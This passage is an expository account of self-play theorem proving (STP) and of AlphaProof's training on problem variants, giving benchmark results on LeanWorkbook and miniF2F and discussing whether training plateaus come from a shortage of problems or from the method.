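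The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one model in two roles. As the conjecturer, the model receives a statement it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) from that proof, and writes a related statement. As the prover, it attempts each of these conjectures and each unproved statement in the collection 32 times. In one example, it started from the statement that (1 + x)² is at least 1 + x² for x between 0 and 1, and conjectured that (1 + x)²ⁿ is at least 1 + xⁿ for every positive whole number n.

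The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, which favours statements just within the prover's reach. The trainer discards conjectures that look complicated but have short proofs, and gives more weight to those that resemble the unproved statements, so that training does not drift towards a few topics. The prover learns to imitate correct proofs from the last three rounds, except proofs of statements it proves at least half the time. In the Isabelle run, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from than the 131 proofs.

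STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean, generated 241 million proofs, and proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. The best previous result with expert iteration was 13.2%, but it came from a different model. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from the same starting models as STP, and STP proved more statements with both checkers for the same number of generated proofs.

The advantage carried over to miniF2F, a separate test of high-school problems. STP started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, and the table also includes the version that DeepSeek had trained further with reinforcement learning:

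| Model | 128 attempts | 3,200 attempts | 25,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | – |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| STP | 61.2% | 65.0% | 67.6% |

With 128 attempts per problem, STP scored higher than DeepSeek's version, which scored 60.2% with 102,400. Some of this lead may come from training on miniF2F's validation problems. A run without them, which lasted only 24 rounds, scored 57.2% with 128 attempts and 61.1% with 3,200.

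The share of LeanWorkbook that STP proved also understates its progress, because many of the statements cannot be proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for instance because the original natural-language problem had left out an assumption. From this sample, they estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. A prover whose gains level off in that range may have run out of provable problems.

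STP learned in rounds by imitating stored proofs, which is close to offline learning within each round. Yet it kept improving for far longer than the three to five rounds after which similar methods usually stall on fixed problem sets. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* found that plain expert iteration, without a conjecturer, can also progress to harder theorems if people supply statements of sufficiently varied difficulty.

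Self-generated conjectures also have limits. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around particular topics and that the changing data can make training unstable. Dong and Ma counter the instability by training the final model from the original one on the proofs collected along the way. Little theory exists so far on how long such a loop can continue. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), most earlier analyses of self-play concern opponents in a game, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate.

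### Training on variants of one problem

A trainer can also generate new problems to help a model solve a single hard one. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, did this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system generated variations of the contest problems and continued training on them during the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

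A model that can't prove a statement may still be able to prove a special case or a weaker version of it, and learning to do so can make the original easier to prove. These variants serve the same purpose as STP's conjectures, but they are all meant to help prove one particular statement.

The contest result does not show how much the variants contributed, because spending the same computing time on more attempts at the original problems might also have produced proofs. AlphaProof had trained on about 100 million formal problems beforehand, and a system with such broad training may benefit from variants where a model trained on a few thousand problems would not.

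### Too few suitable problems or a weak method

A shortage of suitable problems explains much of ProRLv2's plateau. Training on new problems improved the model about seven times as much as further training on the old ones, in less than a third of the computing time. BroRL still got small gains from the old problems by sampling more attempts, so they were not completely exhausted. The effect of the shortage is even clearer in expert iteration on LeanWorkbook, where the same kind of imitation improved the model again once it had provable statements to work on.

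In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO performed much worse than online DPO although both used the same problems, so a shortage of problems cannot explain every difference between methods.

To separate the two causes, a trainer would need four runs from the same starting model: offline and online training, each done once with a fixed problem set and once with a regularly renewed one. If renewal helped both methods equally, the supply of problems would be limiting both. If it helped online training much more, stale attempts would also be holding offline training back. None of these experiments includes all four runs.
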